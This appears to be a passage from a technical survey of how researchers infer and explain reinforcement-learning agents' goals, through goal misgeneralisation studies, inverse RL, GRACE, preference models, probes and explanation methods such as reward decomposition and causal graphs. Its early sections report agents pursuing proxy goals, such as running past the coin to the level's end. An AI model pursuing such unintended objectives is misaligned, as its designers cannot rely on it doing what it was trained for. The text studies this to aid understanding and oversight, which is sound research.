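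More varied training helps, but games differ in how much variety they need. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner. The agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner.

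In two of their other experiments, agents learned different kinds of wrong goal. In one, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In the other, agents needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, including those they had no use for.

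"Get to the end of the level" is only a guess at the CoinRun agent's objective, which could be to move right or to reach the wall behind the coin. To test which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right". However, the network's value estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after it. The output that chooses actions and the output that estimates value had therefore learned different objectives, neither of which was to get the coin.

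An agent that fails in a new environment may be pursuing the wrong goal or no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by comparing two probabilities of the agent's path τ: p_agt(τ), which averages over agents that each pursue some possible goal, and p_dev(τ), which averages over policies without goals. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked to where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.0674 for an agent that got stuck after they moved its starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, and it requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each.

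### What the coin feature did and did not show

In 2020, researchers analysed a CoinRun network and found that it had a feature for coins and that the coin raised its value estimate. Other researchers later tested the same network on levels where the coins had been moved, and it too ran past them to the end.

When the later researchers repeated the analysis on the new levels, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate, and none of the features they found responded to coins regardless of their surroundings. A natural conclusion is that the network had only ever represented the coin at the end of a level, not coins in general.

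A member of the 2020 team agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but pointed out several gaps in the evidence about its network. The network had trained on one of the game's two versions, and the levels with moved coins came from the other, which looks slightly different, so the coin's position was not the only change. The later researchers had also used the new levels both to select the most important features and to measure their effects. A coin feature with a weak effect could have existed without being selected. They could have checked this by selecting features on the original levels and measuring their effects on the new ones.

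Even if the coin had less effect on the value estimate, the cause would be unclear. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, so that the network partly fails to detect it, or they might respond as usual while the later layers give that response less weight. The feature labels are uncertain too, since a feature that gives coins only a little weight may still have coins in most of the images that activate it most. The 2020 network's buzzsaw feature, for example, often responds to platforms without buzzsaws.

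### Inverse reinforcement learning

Langosco and colleagues guessed a few objectives and built levels to tell them apart. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead searches a space of reward functions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises a given reward function, whereas IRL takes the behaviour and a description of the environment and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. In the basic form of IRL, a reward function fits if, in every state, the agent's action is worth at least as much as any alternative.

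Real agents make mistakes, so many methods use a softer condition. The *maximum-entropy* form gives each path τ a probability that grows with its return R(τ):

p(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ))

A path is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose return is one point lower. Researchers then look for the reward function that makes the recorded paths most probable.

We can apply both versions to the fork. Suppose that the rewards for the goal and for each step are known to be 10 and −1, but the agent's lava penalty L is unknown. The short route's advantage over the long one is

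A = 7 − (10 + L)p − 3 = 4 − (10 + L)p

At p = 0, A is 4 whatever the value of L, so the agent takes the short route. At p = 0.5, A is −1 − L/2, which is negative for any L of zero or more, so the agent takes the long route. The agent makes the same choices at these two risks whether the penalty is 0, 20 or a million, so observing those choices repeatedly would not help determine L.

The maximum-entropy form narrows this only a little. Because chance decides whether the agent falls, we apply the formula to expected returns, which makes the probability of the short route 1/(1 + exp(−A)). At p = 0.5, an agent with L = 0 would take the long route only 73% of the time, so a consistent record of long routes is evidence against a penalty of zero. But the probability of the long route is 99.998% for L = 20 and even higher for L = 30. A hundred observations would barely distinguish the two, and a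 larger penalty always fits a record of only long routes better. The evidence against zero also depends entirely on the assumption that the agent makes random mistakes, because an agent that never makes mistakes would always take the long route even with L = 0.

Many IRL methods choose among the remaining reward functions with a rule of thumb. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a standard one, which scores each reward function by how much better it makes the agent's actions than the alternatives, then subtracts λ for each unit of reward. At the fork, raising the penalty L by 1 increases the gap between the routes at p = 0.5 by 0.5. If λ is below 0.5, the rule selects the largest penalty allowed, and if λ is above 0.5, it selects zero. The result depends on the researcher's choice of λ and is not evidence about the agent.

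### Narrowing the penalty by changing the risk

Testing the agent at new values of p provides the missing information. If the agent takes the short route at some p, then A can't be negative, so L is at most 4/p − 10. If it takes the long route, L is at least 4/p − 10. The table shows what a researcher would learn about the cautious agent, which switches routes at p = 0.10, by always testing the midpoint of the range that must contain the switch.

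| Risk tested | Route taken | What is now known about L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Long | At least 6 |
| 0.125 | Long | At least 22 |
| 0.0625 | Short | 22 to 54 |
| 0.0938 | Short | 22 to 32.7 |
| 0.1094 | Long | 26.6 to 32.7 |
| 0.1016 | Long | 29.4 to 32.7 |
| 0.0977 | Short | 29.4 to 31.0 |

The second test already rules out the official penalty of 20. Each further test halves the range of possible switching points, so the researcher can estimate L as precisely as they like.

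This works only because we assumed that the other two rewards were known. The agent would also switch at 0.10 with the official lava penalty and a step penalty of 0.75, and we could never detect the difference by changing p or the length of the long route. We could detect it by placing the goal 12 steps away and letting the agent end the episode at once for a return of 0. With a step penalty of 1, walking to the goal is worth −2, so the agent ends the episode. With a step penalty of 0.75, walking is worth 1, so the agent walks.

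Amin and Singh prove that this strategy works in general if the experimenter can freely choose the environments. They distinguish two sources of ambiguity. No experiment can remove *representational* ambiguity, but it is harmless. For example, doubling all rewards never changes what an optimal agent does. Adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change it either in their setting, where episodes do not end. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in the environments tested, as at p = 0 and p = 0.5.

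Their procedure removes the experimental kind. It first has the agent choose between two states at a time, as in a knockout tournament, to find the states it values most and least. For every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent switches gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best, just as the switching risk gives the lava penalty at the fork. Since one environment can test many states at once, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

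Experimenters rarely have this much freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. They did better by repeatedly choosing the maze that would rule out the most reward functions. Yet *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most IRL research up to then had used one fixed environment.

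### When the agent is wrong about the world

These results assume that the agent acts optimally, which requires it to judge the environment correctly. An agent might have the official lava penalty but overestimate every risk by a third. It would treat p = 0.10 as 0.133 and switch there, as the cautious agent does. IRL would then infer a penalty of 30, even though the agent switched because it misjudged the risk.

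Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and IRL derives a goal from a policy and an environment, so an error about the environment can cause an error in the inferred goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes this relationship and proves that the environment can also be derived from a policy and goals. If an agent accepts goals as instructions and reliably achieves ones with many steps, its choices between goals reveal the transition probabilities of the environment. With slightly different assumptions, the same method recovers what the agent believes these probabilities to be. The method can't be used on an agent like the one at the fork, which takes no instructions.

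A researcher could instead remove the uncertainty at the fork by offering a short route that always ends in lava and a safe route of 40 steps. The safe route is worth −30. The short route is worth −23 if the lava penalty is 20 and −33 if it is 30, so the agent that overestimates risks would take the short route and the agent that dislikes lava more would take the safe one. But an agent may never have met such a choice in training, and CoinRun shows how unreliable it is to assume that an agent follows the same objective in unfamiliar situations. Behaviour in additional environments is evidence about the objective only if the objective stays the same across them.

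### GRACE: reward functions as code

Modern IRL methods often represent the reward as a neural network, which replaces one unreadable model with another. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward function as Python code instead. The language model receives recordings of an expert and writes several candidate functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number. GRACE, short for "Generating Rewards As Code", then scores each candidate r by how well it separates expert states from other states:

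f(r) = E[log D(s)] over expert states + E[log(1 − D(s))] over other states

Here D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. D is close to 1 when the reward is high and close to 0 when it is very low, so a good candidate gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to other states.

GRACE uses an evolutionary search. In each round, it picks candidate reward functions, favouring those with high scores, and shows the language model their code along with states they scored incorrectly. The language model rewrites the code, and GRACE keeps only the best versions for the next round. If necessary, the researchers train an agent on the best reward function and add its episodes to the negative examples. These episodes expose loopholes in the code when the agent collects a high reward without behaving like the expert.

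In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, eight expert recordings per task were enough to produce reward functions that ranked all expert states above all negative ones. To see whether these rewards were also useful for training, Sapora and colleagues compared new agents trained on them with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL, which trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour and was given 2,000 recordings per task. The table shows success rates on some of the tasks.

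| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object at a location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Several tasks at once | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The tasks marked as new were invented so that the language model could not have seen their solutions. These are the most informative tests. In one, even the true reward produced almost no success, so that test shows little about GRACE. In the other, GRACE reached less than half the success rate of the true reward.

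They also tested GRACE on simulated robots, using two language models. It beat GAIL on three of the four robots. On the fourth, a humanoid whose state consists of far more numbers, it earned at most 5,921, against 6,521 for GAIL with 200 recordings. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle with long lists of numbers, and they expect code to work poorly for images. On Android phones, GRACE learned rewards for using the timer and stopwatch from 8 to 12 recordings per task. The negative examples came from other apps, though, so a reward function could score well partly by recognising the clock app.

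GRACE's output is readable code, which is an advantage for explaining an agent. If it returned "reward 1 when the agent reaches the right-hand wall" for a CoinRun agent, a reader would notice the problem at once. But "reward 1 when the agent touches the coin" would fit the original levels equally well, and GRACE cannot distinguish the two rewards without levels on which they differ. Good performance by a newly trained agent would not distinguish them either, since both rewards lead to the same behaviour on the original levels.

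The code may also contain more than the expert's objective. On the task with two doors, agents trained on a correct reward function got stuck, so the researchers had the language model add intermediate rewards that rise steadily along the expert's path. This made learning much faster, but a reader could mistake the added rewards for things the expert valued. The published tests used experts with known tasks, and nobody has yet shown that GRACE can discover an unexpected objective in a trained agent.

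### Predicting preferences from training history

IRL uses only an agent's behaviour, not its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training could be used to predict which goals it will pursue in unfamiliar situations.

Agents trained to reach an object in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. There were 12 possible objects, each black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. Twelve agents trained on one object each for 3 million steps. Copies of each then trained on a second object for another 3 million steps, which produced 96 more agents. A further 190 agents covered other training sequences, including mazes with a second, worthless object as a distraction.

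Each agent then faced mazes with two objects, although nothing in its training had taught it how to choose between two goals. The 24 test objects, which included one new colour and two new shapes, formed 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

To check whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the agent should choose A over B with probability

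1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 76%. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties in which the agent's preference was below 10 percentage points. The scores could not have predicted the agent's preferences this well if those preferences went in circles, such as red over blue, blue over black and black over red.

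Consistent choices don't prove that an agent represents goals or plans to reach them, because a simple reflex to move towards anything red would also produce consistent scores. The agents also ignored most objects. But the scores provide a compact model of what each agent pursues, and comparing them across agents revealed several patterns.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on a red cross, for example, went for other crosses much more than for other red objects. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

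The agents trained in two stages kept pursuing goals from the first stage. For example, an agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had earned any reward in the second stage. Looking only at the latest reward function would therefore miss part of what these agents pursue.

If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on a red cross. Heading for red already worked, so the agent had little reason to learn the shape. For the same reason, reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

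### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with a list w of 10 numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where φ marks its colour and shape. The matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much learning about one affects another. If the agent meets objects A and B, the model predicts that it will choose A with probability

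exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model then simulates the training. In each stage, it adjusts w step by step to raise the probability of reaching the goal, with a bonus, weighted by τ, for keeping some randomness. Without a distracting object, this stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. At that point,

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

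The fraction contains the shortfall between the value the goal should have and the value it already has. Training makes up this shortfall mainly by raising the values of the goal's features, but it can also raise or lower the values of other features through S.

Suppose τ = 0.5, so a goal needs a value of 2, and the agent learns about all features equally fast and separately. Training on a red cross splits the 2 points evenly, which gives red 1 and cross 1. If the next goal is a blue cross, the cross already provides 1 point, so training adds 0.5 to each of its features:

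| Training | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last row reproduces all three effects of two-stage training. Red keeps its value, the shared cross gains value, and blue ends up with half the value it would have had on its own. The model predicts that this agent, given a red ring and a blue ring, will choose red 51% of the time and blue 31%, although its latest goal was blue.

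In the real model, Brown and Young estimated S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, from the agents' choices. According to the estimates, when an agent trains on a red cross, the cross receives about twice as much of the value as the colour red. They compared the model with versions that ignore part of the training history. The table shows the prediction error, measured as the average divergence between predicted and observed choices. For the last column, they estimated the parameters only from agents with one training stage and then predicted the choices of agents with two.

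| Model | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Scores fitted to each agent separately | 0.092 | – |

Ignoring the first stage raises the error by about a third. The order of the stages matters much less, and accounting for it barely improves the model when all agents are included. The last row shows the lowest error that any model with one score per object could reach, so there is still room for improvement. Again excluding near-ties, the model picks the preferred object in 79% or 88% of cases, depending on how one treats episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

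This approach can predict an agent's preferences before anyone tests it, but only after researchers have trained and tested many similar agents. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their objects also consist of two separate features whose values the model can add up, whereas a goal such as "open chests, but only as many as you have keys for" can't be broken down this way.

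### Looking for a goal inside the network

If an agent stored its current goal in its activations, researchers could read the goal directly and test their reading by changing those activations. Earlier work on a maze agent found channels that tracked the cheese, and changing them redirected the agent. Two later studies looked for similar representations in agents with more than one goal.

The first study used Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The researchers trained linear probes on its activations to predict which of several goals it was pursuing. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes that saw only the raw observation. In Craftax, the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it obvious what to do next, so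 the activations contained no additional information about goals. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and transferred the weights that had changed into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new goal as the retrained copy. They think that the agent has separate reflexes for separate goals rather than a general planner with a replaceable goal. The experiment shows that a small change can give the agent a new goal, but not that the original network already contained that goal, because the transferred weights came from a network trained on it.

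The second study examined an agent that plays Heist, a maze game with up to three keys. The agent has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order to open locks, and then reach a gem. The researchers placed each target in turn at the end of the same corridor and found that the same channels responded to all of them, at different strengths, although they had expected separate channels for separate targets. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the targets either.

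This suggested a crude test: shifting every activation in one layer by the same amount. In a maze without locks, with each target in its own arm, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time without the shift. Adding 4.8 to the activations sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, so the shift affected its choice of target more than its ability to navigate.

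The researchers traced this to how the network marks places. Regions that the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Raising all activations therefore makes the early game look like a later stage, when the green key is next. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent always went to the fourth, even though the other three were open and whichever targets they contained. The activations thus seem to represent where to go, not which object to get.

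The evidence for this marking of places is stronger than that from the uniform shifts, because zero is within the activations' normal range, whereas the large shifts create patterns that never occur in play. The researchers also can't fully explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key. Most of the results come from a single version of one small network. Linear probes could identify the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy, but the remaining keys always determine the target. The agent never had to choose between targets in training, so it could do well by learning a fixed order of places to visit.

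## How is an explanation computed from a model of the agent?

A model of an agent may contain thousands of numbers, but a person who asks about one decision needs only a few of them. An explanation function therefore takes a model and a question, uses a selection rule to pick out the part of the model relevant to the question, and presents that part as a sentence, a chart or a video clip. The selection rule matters because two functions with equally accurate models can select different parts and so give different answers.

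| Question | What the function uses | What researchers must record |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action and not that one? | Action values split by type of reward | Each type of reward separately, during training |
| Why this action and not that one? | Decision tree | The agent's states and actions |
| What is the action for? | Causal graph | How each action changed the state |
| What does the agent expect to happen? | Map of expected future states | Expected visits to each state, during training |
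| What is likely to happen next? | Tree of simulated futures | Nothing, but they need a simulator |
| What does the agent do in general? | Policy graph, summary or library of clips | The agent's runs, and for most summaries its action values |

### Splitting action values by type of reward

At the fork with p = 0.10, the action values of 4 and 3 show that an optimal agent prefers the short route, but not why. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, had agents learn a separate action value for each type of reward c. The separate values add up to the usual one:

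Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The fork has three types of reward:

| Route | Goal | Steps | Lava | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| Long | 10 | −7 | 0 | 3 |
| Short minus long | −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 |

The last row is already an explanation. The short route saves 4 points in steps but loses 1 point because the agent sometimes misses the goal and 2 points because it sometimes falls into lava. Three numbers are easy to read, but some tasks have many more types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the video game Dota 2, whose reward combines more than ten types.

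To shorten such lists, they define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which has a positive and a negative part. The positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. At the fork, the disadvantages total 3 points and the saving in steps is worth 4, so the positive part contains only the saving in steps.

The negative part shows why every advantage in the positive part is necessary. To find it, the function adds up all but the smallest advantage in the positive part, then looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds that sum. Here the sum is 0, so either disadvantage is enough, and the function picks the larger one, lava. The complete answer is that the agent takes the short route to save steps, despite the lava.

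The number of reasons in an explanation can change with the risk. At p = 0.15, the agent takes the long route, which gains 1.5 points on the goal and 3 on lava but loses 4 on steps. Neither gain outweighs the loss by itself, so the explanation includes both. Above p = 0.20, the gain on lava alone outweighs the loss on steps, so the explanation omits the goal.

Khan and colleagues assumed the worst possible value for every omitted term, so their explanations tend to be longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values that the agent predicted. Their explanation therefore justifies the choice only if those predictions are right, but it is closer to what the agent based its choice on.

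### Why the parts have to be learned together

An earlier method called HRA trains each part of the action value separately, as if its type of reward were the only one, so the parts can describe different futures. For example, when an agent is about to arrive at the fork with p = 0.10, the goal part is 10, based on the long route, the steps part is −3, based on the short route, and the lava part is 0, based on the long route again. The sum is 7, although neither route is worth more than 4, so the agent would walk to the fork even if it had an alternative worth 5.

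Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state s′. They then move every part towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c and γ is the discount factor. All the parts then describe the same future. The researchers proved that they converge to the correct values when the agent stores its values in a table. For neural networks, they have only experiments.

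In a small grid world, the separate parts of an HRA agent's value estimates helped researchers find out why it got stuck. The agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The agent's values for gold showed that it expected to collect some gold first if it took any other action. It also expected to get the treasure later, so it repeatedly delayed taking it.

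The researchers also trained agents to play Lunar Lander, the landing task that Qian and colleagues used for their surrogates. They found that an HRA agent predicted large positive returns from penalties. A penalty can never add to the return, so this had to be an error, and the researchers traced it to the training software's optimiser. The error would have been hard to notice in the total action value, which mixes positive and negative parts.

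It is less clear that *shaping rewards*, the extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, governed almost all of the agent's decisions, as the paper also concluded. When the well-trained agent fired its main engine near the landing pad, the explanation contained only the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered. But an action value assumes that the agent follows its policy after the action. A competent lander can usually correct a single wrong move, so its risk of crashing is nearly the same whichever action it takes, even if it learned its way of landing to avoid crashes.

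This method doesn't work on a trained agent that learned only total values. It also requires a reward that divides into meaningful types. In CoinRun, only the coin earns a reward, so there would be a single type, and the method would explain every action by the coin, even if the agent runs past it.

### Where two paths in a decision tree part

A decision tree can answer the same question without action values. The function follows the tree to the action the agent took, finds a path to the alternative action, and reports the condition at which the two paths diverge. If a tree for the optimal agent has a single split at 0.133, the answer at p = 0.10 is that the agent takes the short route because the risk is below 0.133.

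In larger trees, many paths can lead to the alternative, so the function needs a rule for choosing one. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts with the split closest to the action. It moves the feature tested there just past the threshold, by 0.01, and checks whether the tree now predicts the alternative. If so, the changed state is the counterfactual, and the explanation gives the feature's values before and after the change.

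The answer then depends on the order of the splits. Suppose the long route takes either 5 or 7 steps. The optimal agent takes the short route when the risk p is below 0.067 or 0.133, respectively. One tree could split on the length first and then on the risk. A second tree could split on the risk at 0.067 and 0.133, and use the length only for risks in between. Both trees have four leaves and match the agent perfectly. But if p is 0.10 and the long route takes 7 steps, the function would return the risk with the first tree and the length of the route with the second. Both answers are correct, and a reader given only one has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

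The tree gives the point at which the agent's choice changes, which the split action values don't show directly. It doesn't show what the agent gains by that choice.

### Causal graphs: what an action is for

People often explain an action by what it leads to. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, computed such explanations for an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. They reduced the game to four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training soldiers and attacking. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey that reproduces their model, nine variables describe the state: the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks; the enemy's location; the number, health and location of the agent's units; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

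The researchers drew arrows between the variables by hand and labelled each arrow with an action. For example, the arrows from depots and barracks to the agent's units are both labelled "train soldiers", because training adds units only if the agent has somewhere to train and supply them. Each set of arrows has an equation that predicts the new value of a variable. The researchers fitted these equations by regression to stored records of the state before and after each action, updating only the equations for the action taken.

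To answer a "why" question, the function follows the arrows from the action to the variables that earn rewards. For example, the agent builds a supply depot to have more depots, which lets it have more units, which lets it destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. The function keeps only the beginning and the end of this chain.

For a "why not" question, the function also computes the chain for the alternative action and keeps only the differences. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The function compares the current number of depots, one, with a better number, three. But the explanation given to the user is only that the agent wants more supply depots in order to destroy more units and buildings. It leaves out both numbers and doesn't mention barracks, so it would answer "Why build a supply depot?" just as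 well.

### What the StarCraft II study found

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, divided equally into four groups. One group only watched videos of the agent. Another received explanations that named a variable the action was likely to increase, based on a template by Khan and colleagues. The other two groups received causal explanations, one in the form described above and the other with more detailed actions. After watching five clips and asking questions about them, the participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They got 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 point for answering "I don't know".

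| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034), but the more detailed version did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who only watched the videos learned very little about predicting the agent.

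Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant variables, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case a good explanation should not make people trust it.

Better predictions do not show that the explanations gave the agent's actual reasons. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that the equations describe the environment rather than the policy, so they explain why an action is a good idea, not why the agent chose it. For example, a causal graph of the fork would explain every short route as a way to save steps, whether the agent weighs the risk or follows grey floors.

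### Adding the action that comes next

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* first studies how people explain agents. Its 30 participants gave 240 explanations, which often mentioned a *distal* action, meaning a later action that the current one makes possible. For example, the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers.

One method combines three models. A small decision tree, with no more leaves than there are actions, imitates the policy. A network trained on recorded sequences predicts the distal action, which is the later action that the current one enables. A hand-drawn causal graph supplies the goal. A typical explanation is that the agent trains soldiers because it has fewer than 18 units, the best number, and that training them will enable it to attack and so destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

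The tree predicts the agent's actions more accurately than the causal equations do. In StarCraft II, its accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 94.7% for linear equations. In MountainCar, the figures were 88.7% and 69.7%.

However, the function reports a condition from the tree only if its variable also lies on the causal chain. This filter is meant to remove irrelevant variables, but it may also remove variables the agent relies on. If an agent at the fork follows the floor colour, a tree could contain a condition on that colour, but nobody would draw a causal arrow from floor colour to lava. The function would then omit the condition that determines the agent's choice.

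In a study, 90 people each saw three StarCraft II scenarios, with a different type of explanation for each. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives both figures for causal explanations in the first scenario. Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the third. In that scenario, participants chose their own next action to support the agent instead of predicting the agent's next action, so it makes sense that knowing what the agent was preparing to do helped them.

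Both causal methods depend on someone who knows the task well enough to draw the graph. A graph of nine variables is manageable, but if the agent's only input is pixels, there are no variables to connect.

### Why expectations can't be recovered from action values

A causal graph represents a researcher's view of an action's consequences, which may differ from what the agent expects. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an agent's action values alone are not, in general, enough to determine which future states contributed to them.

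In the example their proof uses, an agent can move from the starting state to either of two states, and the best action in each earns a reward of 2. The starting state is therefore worth 2 whichever way the agent intends to go. Likewise, if p is exactly 4/30, both routes from the fork are worth 3, so V(fork) = 3 does not show whether the agent expects to walk 7 safe steps or 3 steps beside lava.

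The proof doesn't rule out every explanation computed after training. Researchers who have the policy and a simulator can run the agent and see where it goes. But this shows what will happen to the agent, which may not be what it learned to expect.

Yau and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a *belief map*, H, alongside its action values. For each state and action, the map contains the expected number of later visits to every state, discounted in the same way as rewards. The update has the same form as the one for action values, except that the reward is replaced by a marker, 1_{s,a}, which counts one visit to the current state and action:

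H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1_{s,a} + γH(s′,a⁺) − H(s,a) ]

Here α is the learning rate and a⁺ is the action with the highest value in the next state s′. Because the two updates match, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives back the action value. For the short route at p = 0.10, the map contains 3 steps, 0.9 arrivals at the goal and 0.1 falls into lava, and

3 × (−1) + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 4

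These are the same three terms as in the split action value, before they are multiplied by the rewards. Subtracting the map for the long route gives a contrastive explanation in terms of events. The agent expects 4 fewer steps, 0.1 fewer arrivals at the goal and 0.1 more falls than on the long route.

### What belief maps reveal

The difference between what an agent expects and what actually happens can explain a mistake. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of stored games. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21 if it drew another card, which explains why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating the game from the same position would not have revealed this cause, because it would have shown the real chances instead of the agent's estimate.

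In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity in the proof. In another state, the map showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi in place.

The match between the map and the action values is guaranteed only if the agent stores both in tables that start at zero. Neural networks start with random weights, so their maps are approximations, and Yau and colleagues warn that such a map could misrepresent an agent's intention. The maps also become unwieldy as the number of states grows, and the taxi game has only 500. For larger tasks, they suggest counting expected concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of states.

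A network can also be trained to answer questions about the future. *Interpretable by Design* adds separate outputs to a network that plays grid worlds, including one that marks which squares the agent can reach. When the network was trained only on such questions, the overlap between its marked squares and the correct ones was 0.99 out of 1, but its return was only 0.31, compared with 0.89 for a network trained only to act. After training on both, it scored 0.97 on the reachable squares and 0.82 on return. A network can therefore give correct answers about its environment and still act badly, so these answers aren't evidence of why it acts as it does.

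### SPOT: simulating the next few steps

If nobody recorded an agent's expectations during training, a simulator can at least show what is likely to happen next. SPOT, the method in *SPOTting the Future*, draws 100 actions from the policy in the current state. It makes a branch for each distinct action, labels the branch with that action's count, and simulates the next state. It then repeats this in each new state, to a depth of three actions.

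The explanation compares two paths through this tree. One always follows the most frequent action, and the other starts with the second most frequent action and follows the most frequent one after that. For both paths, SPOT records how quantities such as the reward, the value estimate and the length of the queues change. It adds up the points in favour of each path and recommends that a human operator trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

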